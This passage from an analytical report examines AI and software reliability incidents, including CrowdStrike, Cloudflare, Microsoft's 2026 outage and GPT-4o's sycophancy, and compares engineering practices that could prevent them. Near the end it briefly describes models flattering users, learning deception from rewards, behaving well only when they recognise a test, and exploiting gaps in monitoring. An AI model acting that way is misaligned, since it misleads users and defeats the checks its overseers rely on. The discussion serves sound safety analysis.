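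The idea of a broken assumption is less useful for learned behaviour. Ariane's board recommended checking the range of every variable in the flight software. A language model's weights have no variable for flattery, and nobody can list all the situations in which a model will behave well. An engineer would not learn what to check from being told that GPT-4o's sycophancy came from a broken assumption that users' thumbs-up ratings reward good answers, because almost any mistake can be described in such general terms.

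A model can also learn assumptions about its setting that nobody programmed. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b kept calling an editing tool that its harness did not provide, probably because it had learned to use that tool in training. Programmers can find the assumptions in reused code by reading it, but to find those in a reused model, they have to rely on the developer's documentation or test the model in the new setting.

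## Updates pushed to every machine at once

Knight Capital's forgotten code was active on only one of eight servers until engineers accidentally restored it on the others. Many companies send a change to all their machines, or all their customers' machines, within minutes, so a faulty change affects nearly every machine.

### Why data files travel faster than code

Large software companies usually release new code in stages. They might install it on 1% of their machines, wait, and go on to 10% if nothing breaks. Configuration and data files that a program reads while it runs, such as a list of blocked addresses, often skip these stages. An unusual file can trigger a fault that has been in the program for months, but engineers tend to think of these files as safer than code because the program itself stays the same.

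Speed is a better reason for skipping the stages. Security companies update their files to keep up with attackers, and a delay leaves customers unprotected. Suppose a share q of updates are faulty and crash every machine that receives them. Attackers would hit a share a of the unprotected machines per hour, and staging delays most of the rollout by d hours. If the first stage reveals the fault, and a crashed machine is as bad as a hacked one, staging is worthwhile when

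q > a × d

If one update in 1,000 is faulty and staging delays each update by an hour, staging is worthwhile unless attackers would hit more than one unprotected machine in 1,000 during that hour. Probably few attacks spread that fast. But a hacked machine can be much worse than a crashed one, so the case for staging is weaker when an attack is already under way.

### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike sells a security program called Falcon. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where one mistake can crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a data file that crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft estimated at the time that the file had affected about 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

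The file contained rules for recognising attacks. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that each rule of this type could set conditions on 21 values, but Falcon's code supplied only 20. The mismatch had existed since February. It did no harm as long as every rule had a wildcard, which accepts any value, in the last field, because the program then never read the 21st value. One of the new rules had a specific condition there, so the program tried to read the missing value, went past the end of the list in memory and crashed, which also crashed Windows.

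CrowdStrike had several checks that could have caught the mismatch:

| Check | Why the fault got through |
|---|---|
| Building the program | Nothing compared the number of fields with the number of values |
| 12 automated test cases | All the rules had a wildcard in the 21st field |
| Stress test | The test rule accepted any value |
| Earlier rules sent to customers | They also had wildcards there |
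| Validation of the new file | The validator assumed that the program would supply 21 values |

The validator checked the file against the written definition of the format, which had 21 fields, and not against the program that would read it. The file matched that definition, so stricter validation of the same kind would not have helped. But a test computer would probably have crashed when it loaded the new file.

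CrowdStrike puts each new version of the program through extensive tests, including a certification scheme run by Microsoft. These tests use the data files current at the time, so a certified program can later receive a file that nobody has tested with it. Falcon also includes machine learning models, but CrowdStrike builds those into the program, so they go through the slower release process. The company describes the faulty rules as separate from its AI, so the incident is relevant here because of how CrowdStrike delivered the update, not as an AI failure.

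Ten days later, about 99% of the Windows machines running Falcon were back online. Recovery was slow partly because Falcon's driver loads early when a computer starts, so a machine could crash again before it received a corrected file.

CrowdStrike has since corrected the number of values and stopped the program from reading past the end of the list. It now tests every field with a real condition and tests every new rule before release. It also hired two outside companies to review its code and processes. New rules now go to a small group of machines first and then to successively larger groups, with a waiting period at each step, and customers can choose when and where to install them. Most of these changes guard against particular mistakes, but the staged rollout can also limit the damage from unforeseen ones.

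### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors. Its bot detection service uses a machine learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a program rather than a person, and website owners can use the score to block bots. The model needs a file that lists its input features. Cloudflare generates a new version of this file every five minutes and sends it to its whole network, because bots change their tactics quickly.

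Cloudflare (2025) traces the outage to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC. The program that generated the feature file queried the columns of a table without specifying which database the table was in. Before the change, the query returned only one set of columns. Afterwards it also returned columns from the underlying tables that held the same data, so features appeared in the file more than once.

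The software that handled web traffic set aside memory for at most 200 features. The model used about 60, so the limit seemed generous, but the new file exceeded it. (Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, which would give only about 120 features. It also says the database returned "more than" twice as many rows, so the true increase was presumably larger.) The code could not handle the resulting error and crashed. Visitors to many websites saw an error page.

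Cloudflare was updating its database in stages, but this did not limit the damage. Each new file came from whichever part of the database ran the query, and then went everywhere. If engineers had updated 10% of the database and the query ran on a random part of it, each file would have had a 10% chance of being faulty. The chance of at least one faulty file among the 12 generated in an hour would be

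1 − 0.9¹² = 72%

So a staged change can still have a global blast radius if something downstream of it spreads the result to every machine.

The staging also confused the engineers, because good and bad files alternated for a while and the network repeatedly recovered and failed. This looked like an attack, especially because Cloudflare's status page, which runs on other companies' systems, happened to go down too. An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, within minutes of the first errors, but engineers did not stop the faulty files until 14:24. They then sent out an older version, and most traffic was back to normal by 14:30.

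The AI component failed even though its model had learned nothing wrong. With the same weights and the correct feature file, it would have kept scoring requests as it had that morning. The failure would not have happened if everything around the weights had worked, so by this report's test it was a conventional fault. It also resembles data errors in recommendation systems, and a simple check that each feature appears only once would have caught it.

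Cloudflare's planned repairs include checking its own configuration files as strictly as it checks customers' input, adding more switches that turn a feature off everywhere, and reviewing how its software handles errors. The list does not include a staged rollout for the feature file. A short one seems feasible, since the automated test detected the crashes within a few minutes. If each file went to a few machines five minutes early, the rest of the network would run a file one version older, which is a minor drawback. The program could also have kept its last working file when it received one it couldn't load.

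### The outages of November 2026

Nine large organisations had widely reported outages between 12 and 17 November 2026. Surfing Complexity's *Incidents in the news*, a review by a blog about software failures, collected what was known at the time:

| Date | Organisation | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft 365 | An old defect that appeared under heavy load |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | An overloaded network, possibly because of a new router |
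| 13 November | Workday | A backup site that wrote to live databases |
| 13 November | Anthropic | None published |
| 16 November | United Airlines | None published |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | A patch for security flaws in PHP, a programming language |
| 17 November | Apple | An internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott | None published |

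Many people suspected that the outages had a common cause. AI tools had made security flaws much easier to find, and companies were rushing to fix them. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed about 1,400 flaws in its October update, compared with about 170 a year earlier. It also relays a report, based on three unnamed sources, that bank executives and the NSA had privately blamed rushed fixes in conversations with members of Congress. *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio publicly said patching was causing some short-term disruption, but that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, saw no indication that the outages were related.

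Surfing Complexity found explicit reports of patching work only for the NSA's outage. Apple's update may have contained security fixes, and so may some of the changes behind the unexplained outages, but nobody has shown this. The evidence that rushed patching was the main cause of the cluster is therefore weak. The general worry is still reasonable, because engineers who install more changes with less testing should expect more failures. They may not need to rush every patch. Attackers are known to have used 1,363 (about 1.4%) of the 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026, but nobody knows in advance which ones they will choose.

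Microsoft's outage is the best documented of the nine, and it does not fit the theory well. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), the final version from 20 November, attributes the outage to a hidden defect in a Windows configuration used by the servers that direct traffic to Exchange Online, its email service. The defect had arrived in July with an update that was a fix, although Microsoft has not described that update as a security patch. Three conditions then coincided on 12 November: planned maintenance had reduced the number of available servers, traffic from the video-calling service Teams had moved to the same servers, and North American use was at its peak.

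Microsoft tests changes in laboratories and on small parts of its network before releasing them widely, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft bug undetected since July triggered worldwide outage* (2026). But the laboratory tests used weaker computers, and the defect was worse on powerful ones. The early stages of a rollout can reveal only faults triggered by the conditions at the time. By November the update was too old for a simple rollback, so engineers had to write a new fix.

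The fault spread because the system automatically sent traffic from failed servers to healthy ones. With 14% of the servers out of service, each remaining server already carried about 16% more traffic than usual, and every further failure added to the load. Microsoft divides its network into partitions to contain such problems, but they did not contain this one. Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026), which uses traffic data from many internet providers, shows that email traffic collapsed around the world within about 20 minutes.

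Recovery was slow for a similar reason. Phones and computers kept trying to reconnect, which raised attempts to as much as 68% above normal. Restarted servers failed again under the backlog. Researchers call this a metastable failure, in which overload keeps the system down after the original cause has gone. By Microsoft's account, as summarised in 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, the disruption lasted almost 24 hours.

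The outage also affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, although AI had not caused it. In an early statement quoted in *Microsoft Outage* (Tsai, 2026), Microsoft said the incident was "not related to cyber or AI / agents" and blamed an earlier upgrade of network capacity. The summary in the final report doesn't mention that upgrade. First explanations often change, which is another reason to be cautious about the eight other outages.

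### How far the comparison holds for AI services

AI providers have at least as much central control as CrowdStrike had. A provider can replace a model, edit a system prompt or tighten a filter, and every user's next request will go through the new version. Providers also have the same motive to hurry. If people discover a new way around a model's refusals, the provider will want to block it everywhere that day, so safety fixes may be especially likely to skip the usual rollout stages.

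A fault at one provider can also affect many companies' products. A law firm's research assistant, a school's tutoring program and a shop's chatbot may all use the same model without their users knowing. The providers in turn share suppliers. ilert's *Postmortem Library* lists ChatGPT among the services that Cloudflare's outages have disrupted.

The damage depends on how much of a product stops working when the AI does. Falcon's crash disabled computers that could have run without it, and a missing bot score made whole websites unreachable. If a hospital's software can't summarise a patient's notes, doctors can still read them, unless the programmers made the summary a required step. This fallback is weaker when companies let AI agents run a whole process.

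Customers can partly protect themselves by pinning a model, which means requesting a specific dated version. They then get the same weights until the provider retires that version, so an update like the sycophantic GPT-4o would not reach them. Similarly, programmers who used Claude through their own software avoided the faulty changes to Claude Code. But pinning the weights does not freeze the rest of the serving stack. The defective kernels that made ChatGPT produce gibberish in February 2024 could have done the same to a pinned model on the same chips. Old software can also have faults, as Azure's customers found when an outdated version of vLLM ignored their reasoning settings.

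Fast central rollback is the main advantage AI services have over CrowdStrike. The model runs on the provider's machines, so engineers can restore the old version for everyone without touching a single customer's computer. A rough measure of the total exposure is

exposure = users affected × (hours to notice + hours to repair)

If a faulty update crashes a service with a million users, and it takes 5 minutes for an alarm to go off and another 55 to roll the update back, the exposure is a million user-hours. GPT-4o's flattery lasted about four days from the start of the rollout to the end of the rollback, which would be about 96 million user-hours for the same number of users. An hour with a flattering assistant usually does less harm than an hour without a service that people depend on, but for a few vulnerable users it could do more.

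Most of those four days passed before the rollback began. Slow detection also weakens a staged rollout, because each stage limits the damage only if it lasts long enough for engineers to notice the fault. Ten minutes may be enough to notice a crash. But if a change in behaviour takes three days to notice, a one-day trial with 1% of users will end without an alarm, and the provider will release the change to everyone else.

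Using several providers helps most when their failures are independent. Suppose two providers are each unavailable 1% of the time. If their outages are unrelated, both will be down 0.01% of the time. But if a tenth of each provider's downtime comes from a supplier they share, both will be down about 0.11% of the time, or eleven times as often. These figures are invented, but ChatGPT and Claude have had outages on the same day more often than chance would suggest.

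Switching suppliers can also overload the new one, much as traffic from Teams helped bring down Microsoft's email servers. A prompt or harness built for one model may work badly with another, so a company should test its backup in advance. A second supplier helps against a fault that nobody has noticed only if the company regularly compares the two models' answers.

During Cloudflare's outage, the same faulty file caused an obvious failure in one version of its traffic software and a less visible one in another. The company was replacing the old version at the time. Customers on the new version got error pages, which automated tests detect easily. The old version did not crash, but it gave every request a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked bots turned away many real visitors. Websites that ignored the score were unaffected. Engineers moved some services to the old version during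 the outage because it did less damage. An AI provider that monitors only crashes and error codes would miss a failure like the incorrect bot scores.

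## How much mature software practice could prevent

Simple checks could have caught most of the faults described so far. A second technician could have noticed that one of Knight Capital's eight servers still had the old code, and Cloudflare could have checked that each feature appeared only once in its file. But the right check is easy to pick after a failure, and no company can run every conceivable check in advance. A better guide to how much mature practice could prevent is how often ordinary checks catch faults.

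### Simple tests and careful review

Some of the best figures come from software unrelated to AI. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) randomly sampled 198 serious failures from the bug trackers of five widely used systems that store or process data on many machines. Forty-eight were catastrophic, meaning they affected all or most users.

In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software detected a minor error and signalled it correctly, but the error-handling code was faulty. In 35% of the failures, that code was carelessly written: it did nothing (or only wrote a log entry), shut down the whole cluster of machines in response to almost any error, or contained a programmer's note such as "TODO". In another 23%, the logic was so wrong that any test that ran those lines, or a more careful review, would have exposed it. Simple checks could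 therefore have caught the faults behind 58% of the catastrophic failures.

With only 48 cases, the margin of error on that figure is about 14 percentage points either way. It also depends on hindsight, since Yuan and colleagues knew where each bug was. They got stronger evidence by writing a program, Aspirator, to search for the careless patterns without knowing in advance where the bugs were. They ran it on nine systems whose developers already used other bug-finding tools. It reported 121 new bugs and 379 bad practices, and developers confirmed or fixed 143 of these.

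The same mistakes occur in AI services. Microsoft's engineers once left an invalid model answering requests because their code ignored an error during deployment. But only one of the 48 catastrophic failures was an incorrect result, and most of the others were crashes, lost data or systems that stopped responding. The 58% figure is therefore weak evidence about fluent wrong answers, for which testers often have no test oracle.

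### Matching practices to faults

| Practice | Fault it could have stopped or limited | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Peer review and simple tests | OpenAI's flipped reward sign | Could have caught 58% of catastrophic failures in Yuan and colleagues' sample |
| Version control and review for prompts and settings | The unauthorised change to Grok's prompt | Anthropic has tightened its controls but gives no figures |
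| Schema checks | Missing features in Google Play's live data | App installs rose by 2% after the repair |
| Staged rollout | CrowdStrike's faulty data file | Changes triggered 68% of Google's outages, which is an upper limit on what it could help with |
| Rollback | GPT-4o's flattery | Ended 15.2% of severe AI incidents at Microsoft |
| Automatic halt | Knight Capital's runaway orders | An enforced $100 million limit would have acted within about 40 seconds |
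| Conformance test | Azure's ignored reasoning setting | Azure's median score rose from 80.0% to 93.3% after the repair |
| Readiness checklist | The missing test for sycophancy | A high score shows preparation, not fewer failures |

These figures measure different things, so they don't rank the practices. The Google Play and Azure results each show the effect of one repair made after a check had revealed a fault, while the Knight Capital figure is a calculation. Rollback shortens an incident but does not prevent it. In Chen and colleagues' Microsoft records, engineers restored an earlier version of the software in 8.9% of severe incidents and an earlier configuration in 6.3%.

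Reviewing a configuration change is useful only if somebody can tell from the change that it is wrong. In Yuan and colleagues' full sample, configuration changes played a part in 23% of failures, but only 30% of those changes involved incorrect settings. The rest were valid changes, many of which switched on a rarely used feature that turned out to be broken. A reviewer would have approved them, while a test that ran the program with the new setting could have revealed the problem. (Incorrect settings are probably more common than this, because users often report them in forums, which the study did not cover.)

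Anthropic seems to have drawn a similar conclusion from its problems with Claude Code. It now runs a broad set of evaluations on every change to the program's system prompt, separately for each model. The breadth makes sense, since a narrower set had missed the 3% drop. Anthropic has also built tools for reviewing and auditing prompt changes. Any change that might make the model less capable will have a waiting period and a gradual rollout.

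Automatic halts can do harm as well as good. One careless pattern that Yuan and colleagues found was software shutting down an entire cluster because of an error it could have survived. Ariane 5's guidance units also shut down when they should have kept running. A trading firm can usually stop sending orders safely, but a rocket can't safely stop its guidance in flight. Engineers have to decide for each product whether stopping is safer than continuing with a possible error. That decision is easier for a chatbot that helps with essays than for one that hospital staff rely on at night.

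Google's ML Test Score, which Breck, Cai and colleagues published in 2017, is a checklist of 28 tests in four groups: data, model, infrastructure and monitoring. A team earns half a point for running a test by hand and recording the result, and a full point for running it automatically. The final score is the lowest of the four group totals, so excellent data checks cannot make up for poor monitoring. A team with totals of 6, 5, 4 and 1 scores 1. But a checklist covers only what its writers thought of. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o, for instance, did not cover sycophancy.

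### A worked estimate

A rough estimate of the preventable share of incidents, P, adds up the causes:

P = s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + … + s₅f₅

Here s is a cause's share of incidents, and f is the fraction of those incidents that better practice would stop or keep from becoming severe. The values of s below are Chen and colleagues' figures for severe incidents at Microsoft. The values of f are assumptions, and only the high value for code bugs is supported by a measurement, since it is close to Yuan and colleagues' 58%.

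| Cause | Share | Low f (assumed) | High f (assumed) | Prevented, low | Prevented, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 27.2% | 10% | 50% | 2.7% | 13.6% |
| Configuration | 24.5% | 30% | 80% | 7.4% | 19.6% |
| Code bugs | 21.5% | 20% | 60% | 4.3% | 12.9% |
| Customers' usage | 14.1% | 5% | 30% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Operator error | 12.7% | 30% | 80% | 3.8% | 10.2% |
| Total | 100% | | | 18.9% | 60.5% |

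Configuration and operator error have the highest preventable fractions because many of these mistakes are easy to catch automatically. Software can reject a configuration with a missing setting or warn engineers a week before a credential expires. Spare machines can keep a worn-out graphics chip from causing a severe incident, though review can't prevent the wear itself. Customers will always do unexpected things, but limits on request size would help.

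On these assumptions, better practice would prevent between about a fifth and three fifths of severe incidents. The range is wide because few of the fractions are based on measurements. Configuration faults account for 12 of the 42 percentage points between the low and high totals, more than any other cause, so a good study of how many of them staged rollouts catch would narrow the range the most.

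The high total may be too optimistic for two reasons. Microsoft already reviews, tests and stages its changes, so the incidents in the database are those that got past these checks, and their faults are probably harder to catch than average. Different checks also tend to miss the same faults. If a review and a test each catch half of all faults independently, they catch 75% together, but if they miss the same half, they still catch only 50%. Several of CrowdStrike's checks used rules with a wildcard in the same field, so none of them exposed the missing value.

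The estimate could be too low for a company with much weaker practices than Microsoft's, because such a company would still have many faults that are easy to prevent.

### From incidents to harm

Preventing 60% of severe service incidents would not reduce the harm from AI by 60%. Chen and colleagues counted disruptions to one company's cloud services, and such records seldom include failures caused by a model's learned behaviour. Suppose conventional faults cause a share w of all AI harm, and better practice prevents a fraction P of the incidents. If it also prevented about the same fraction of the harm from conventional faults, total harm would fall by about w × P.

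| Share of harm from conventional faults (w) | Reduction in total harm, low P | Reduction in total harm, high P |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 6% |
| 50% | 9% | 30% |
| 90% | 17% | 54% |

Nobody has a good estimate of w, and it probably varies a lot between products. Outages may cause most of the harm from a program that drafts marketing emails, but bad advice is likely to matter more for an AI companion that people confide in.

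The amount of harm that better practice prevents also depends on how severe the prevented incidents would have been. Suppose a company has ten incidents in a year, nine that do one unit of harm each and one that does 91. If better practice stops six of the small ones, it prevents 60% of the incidents but only 6% of the harm. If it stops only the large one, it prevents 10% of the incidents and 91% of the harm.

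The Microsoft records end in February 2024, when most language models did little more than answer questions. Configuration faults matter more when models act on their own, because a wrong permission can let a model do things nobody intended. For example, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists sandboxes, or closed-off computing environments, as a safeguard during research, but a sandbox works only if engineers set it up correctly.

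### More code, and less review per line

The estimate also assumes that companies keep changing their software at the same pace, but AI has made writing code much faster. By April 2026, nearly 70% of the newly submitted code at Google whose authorship the company could trace was AI-generated (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026, *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production*). At Meta, the number of lines in a typical change submitted by a person rose by 105.9% in a year, and the number of changes per developer rose by 51% (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026, *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*). If both figures cover the same changes, each developer now submits about 3.1 times as much code (2.06 × 1.51).

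Human reviewers have not been able to keep up with the number of code changes. The share of Meta's changes reviewed within 24 hours is falling, and some large groups have had thousands of changes waiting for review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar trend in open-source projects for AI research and development. People reviewed about 80% of the changes written without AI. The rate for changes written with AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower, and it dropped below 30% for accounts that submit large numbers of changes automatically.

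By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for changes written with AI and to 46% for other changes. Part of this fall may reflect longer changes, since the same number of comments on a change twice as long means half as many per line. Even so, each line now receives less attention, including in code written by people.

### How reliable AI-written code is

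Most recent measurements do not show that AI-written code is much worse than code written by people. If it were, its growing volume would be alarming. Tran and colleagues tracked 3.52 million changes and found that engineers later reversed AI-written C++ changes about 0.9 times as often as those written by people. The AI-written changes were about 1.3 times as likely to cause build failures and warnings from sanitizers, tools that detect memory errors and similar faults while a program runs. A plausible reading is that AI made more mistakes but Google's checks caught most of the extra ones. AI-written functions were also less efficient, and Tran and colleagues estimated the extra use of computing resources at 5–8%.

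Results from other projects are mixed:

- *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026) looked for changes that could break other code relying on the edited part. It found them in 3.45% of 23,333 patches by AI agents and 7.40% of 36,991 patches by people.
- *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examined whether programmers at one company had to fix bugs more often after submitting AI-written changes. They did, by 5.3 percentage points within a week, but they also added new features more often, by nearly as much. The difference was 0.3 points, well within chance.
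- *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports that developers reversed the changes of one agent, OpenHands, 34% more often than people's. Yet when a person later fixed a bug in a file, the change just before the fix came from OpenHands only 0.38 times as often as its share of all changes would predict.

The two results for OpenHands point in opposite directions, so the conclusion depends heavily on the measure. None of these studies assigned tasks to people and AI at random, so AI may have received easier work. Together, the studies are moderately good evidence that an average AI-written change is about as safe as a person's once it has passed a company's checks, but weaker evidence about code that few people have checked.

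The checks an AI makes as it works also matter. *Between the Commits* (2026) analysed transcripts from a project written entirely by Claude. Claude wrote code in 105 cases, and in 15 of them it made an error and corrected it before saving the change. Four of the errors were in the program itself, and the rest were in its tests or came from failing to update them. Studies that look only at saved changes miss such errors, which is why nobody has a comparable figure for people.

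*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, 2026) tracked the problems that automatic analysis found in 302,600 AI-written changes, and 22.7% of those problems were still present in the latest version of the code. Many were matters of style or maintainability, so this figure is not a rate of dangerous bugs.

### Whether more code has meant more incidents

Even if AI-written code has no more bugs per line than human-written code, tripling the amount of code could triple the number of bugs. Under the high assumption above, better practice prevents 60% of incidents from code bugs. That would leave 3.1 × 0.4 = 1.24 times as many incidents as before, so the extra code would more than cancel the benefit. This assumes that incidents grow in proportion to lines of code, which is probably too pessimistic because some of the new code is tests and small clean-ups.

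In its annual survey of software teams, Google Cloud (2025) found that teams that use more AI tend to release less stable software. It concludes that making more changes causes instability unless a team has strong automated tests, mature version control and fast feedback. However, the link between AI use and instability is a correlation, and teams that adopt AI eagerly may also take more risks in general.

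Faros AI, a company that sells tools for measuring engineering work, reports much larger effects. With high AI adoption, incidents per change rose by 242.7% and incidents per month by 57.9%. If incidents per change were 3.4 times as high and monthly incidents only 1.6 times as high, the number of changes must have fallen by more than half, but Faros AI also reports that the rate of completed changes rose by 16.2%. This inconsistency may arise because the figures are averages over different groups of companies. The monthly figure is easier to believe, but neither shows that AI caused the increase.

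Faros AI also found 28.7% more bugs per change, but the changes were 51% larger, so bugs per line would have fallen by about 15%. This fits the other evidence that the amount of code is a bigger problem than its quality.

### AI as a reviewer

AI can also help with the review it has made necessary. Anthropic later ran its automated reviewer on the changes that caused Claude Code's caching bug, and gave it the related code as well. The reviewer found the bug when it used Claude Opus 4.7, but not when it used the older Opus 4.6. This suggests that newer models can find faults caused by several components interacting, which human reviewers often struggle to find.

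It is still only one bug, and Anthropic already knew these changes contained it. In daily use, a reviewer also has to avoid raising too many false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 changes are faulty, and an AI reviewer flags 90% of the faulty ones and 5% of the others. It will raise 9 correct alarms and about 50 false ones, so engineers may stop reading them carefully. Anthropic did not report a false-alarm rate. A model may also miss the same mistakes when reviewing code as when writing it, much as Ariane 5's identical units failed together.

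Meta has more experience with large-scale AI review. Its system, RADAR, puts each change through several filters, including a model that predicts how likely the change is to cause an incident. A language model then reads the code and approves it only if its confidence is at least 8 out of 10 and it finds only safe kinds of edit, such as removing unused code. Automated tests follow. RADAR has approved and released more than 331,000 changes. Engineers reversed the changes it reviewed a third as often as other changes, and incidents were a fiftieth as common among them.

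Much of this difference arises because RADAR avoids risky changes, which remain in the comparison group. In an example from Adams and colleagues, the risk model flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% of changes would then contain 40% of the faulty ones, so before any review, a flagged change would be about 13 times (6 / 0.44) as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one. RADAR is good evidence that a company can identify many changes that need little human attention, but not that AI reviews a given change better than a person.

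RADAR also limits the damage from its mistakes. Meta's AI coding tool follows standard instructions for each type of task, and RADAR can approve the tool's changes without human review only if those instructions have caused no incidents in the past 60 days. Each set of instructions also has a daily limit.

### Four explanations of accidents

How much people expect better software practice to prevent depends on what they think causes incidents. Reliability engineers, who keep large computer systems running, see mostly familiar problems. McGlohon argues that the seemingly magical part of machine learning is "just another limited-observability system", meaning one whose inner workings are hard to see. She advises making failures obvious, validating every change to code and data, agreeing on what data a model needs, and planning for backlogs. Conventional faults account for most of the incidents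 that operators record, which is good support for her view. Other specialists are more cautious. O'Reilly's *Incident Response*, a chapter from a book on reliable machine learning, warns that incidents in these systems can need very different handling because the systems are so closely tied to users' behaviour and events in the world.

The sociologist Charles Perrow was much more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he argued that a system that is both complex and tightly coupled will eventually have a serious accident, however good its staff and components are. Complexity lets parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see. Tight coupling means that one event leads to the next too quickly for anybody to intervene. Extra safeguards may make matters worse, because each is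 another part that can interact with the rest.

Some AI incidents fit this description closely. Claude Code's caching bug came from the interaction of three components. In Microsoft's outage of November 2026, a safeguard that moved traffic away from failed servers overloaded the healthy ones. In Perrow's view, a company should loosen the connections, for example by making sure staff can work without the AI, and should not build some systems at all.

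Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the Therac-25 investigation, thinks accidents are preventable but that engineers often misidentify their causes. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argues that an accident can happen even if every part works as specified. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft lost in 1999. Its legs probably produced a brief signal as they unfolded, and the software treated this as a landing and shut off the engines too early. The sensors and the software both worked as specified. Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. She thinks engineers should start with the outcomes they want to avoid, work out what must never happen, and give somebody the information and authority to prevent it.

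Her approach suits the GPT-4o update better than a search for bugs does. The software did what OpenAI's engineers had chosen, so debugging would not have prevented the failure. A better release process could have, since nothing in the existing one was set up to stop a sycophantic model.

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, worry that even a well-run process might miss a harmful model. Training code can be free of bugs and still produce one, because the reward is only a substitute for what its designers want. OpenAI's goblins are a harmless example of a reward that worked as built but had an effect nobody foresaw. A model could learn to deceive its users in the same way, if deception earned higher rewards. Testing would then be less reliable, because a capable model might behave well whenever it recognised a test.

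Alignment researchers still care about engineering. Redwood Research argues that process faults such as accidental grading are dangerous because they corrupt the measurements a company uses to decide whether a model is safe. Training tends to make a model look good, so it can remove the visible signs of a fault while leaving the harmful effects in place. A small gap in monitoring can also matter more than in ordinary software, because a capable model might find and exploit it.

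### Where the explanations disagree about facts

Much of the apparent disagreement is about emphasis, since a company can fix its bugs, simplify its systems, set better requirements and study its models' goals. But some of the claims conflict and could be tested.

Perrow and the reliability engineers disagree about whether safeguards reduce accidents in complex systems. Yuan and colleagues' study partly supports both. In 77% of the failures, more than one event was necessary, and the order usually mattered. Testers would have had great difficulty anticipating these combinations, as Perrow would expect. But simple tests of error-handling code could have prevented 58% of the catastrophic failures without anyone anticipating the combinations. And 98% of the failures could occur with three machines or fewer, so engineers could have reproduced them on a small test system. For this kind of software,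 the evidence favours the engineers. Perrow may still be right about the other 42% of catastrophic failures, and perhaps about disasters too rare to appear in a sample of 198 failures.

Leveson and the engineers differ on how often the parts are at fault. Yuan and colleagues took their cases from databases of software bugs, where a flawed requirement would seldom appear, so their 92% contradicts her less than it seems to. Official investigators, who look at the whole organisation, found flawed requirements in both the Ariane 5 and Tempe accidents. Each method tends to reveal the causes it is designed to detect. A fairer test would have the same people examine the code, requirements and decisions behind each harmful AI incident in a random sample.

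The sharpest factual dispute is about how much future harm will come from learned behaviour. Reliability engineers can point to years of incidents that mostly had ordinary causes. Alignment researchers reply that the models involved were not capable enough to do great damage on purpose, so these incidents are weak evidence about more capable models. Better incident records would help measure what share of present harm comes from learned behaviour, but they can't determine what later models will do.
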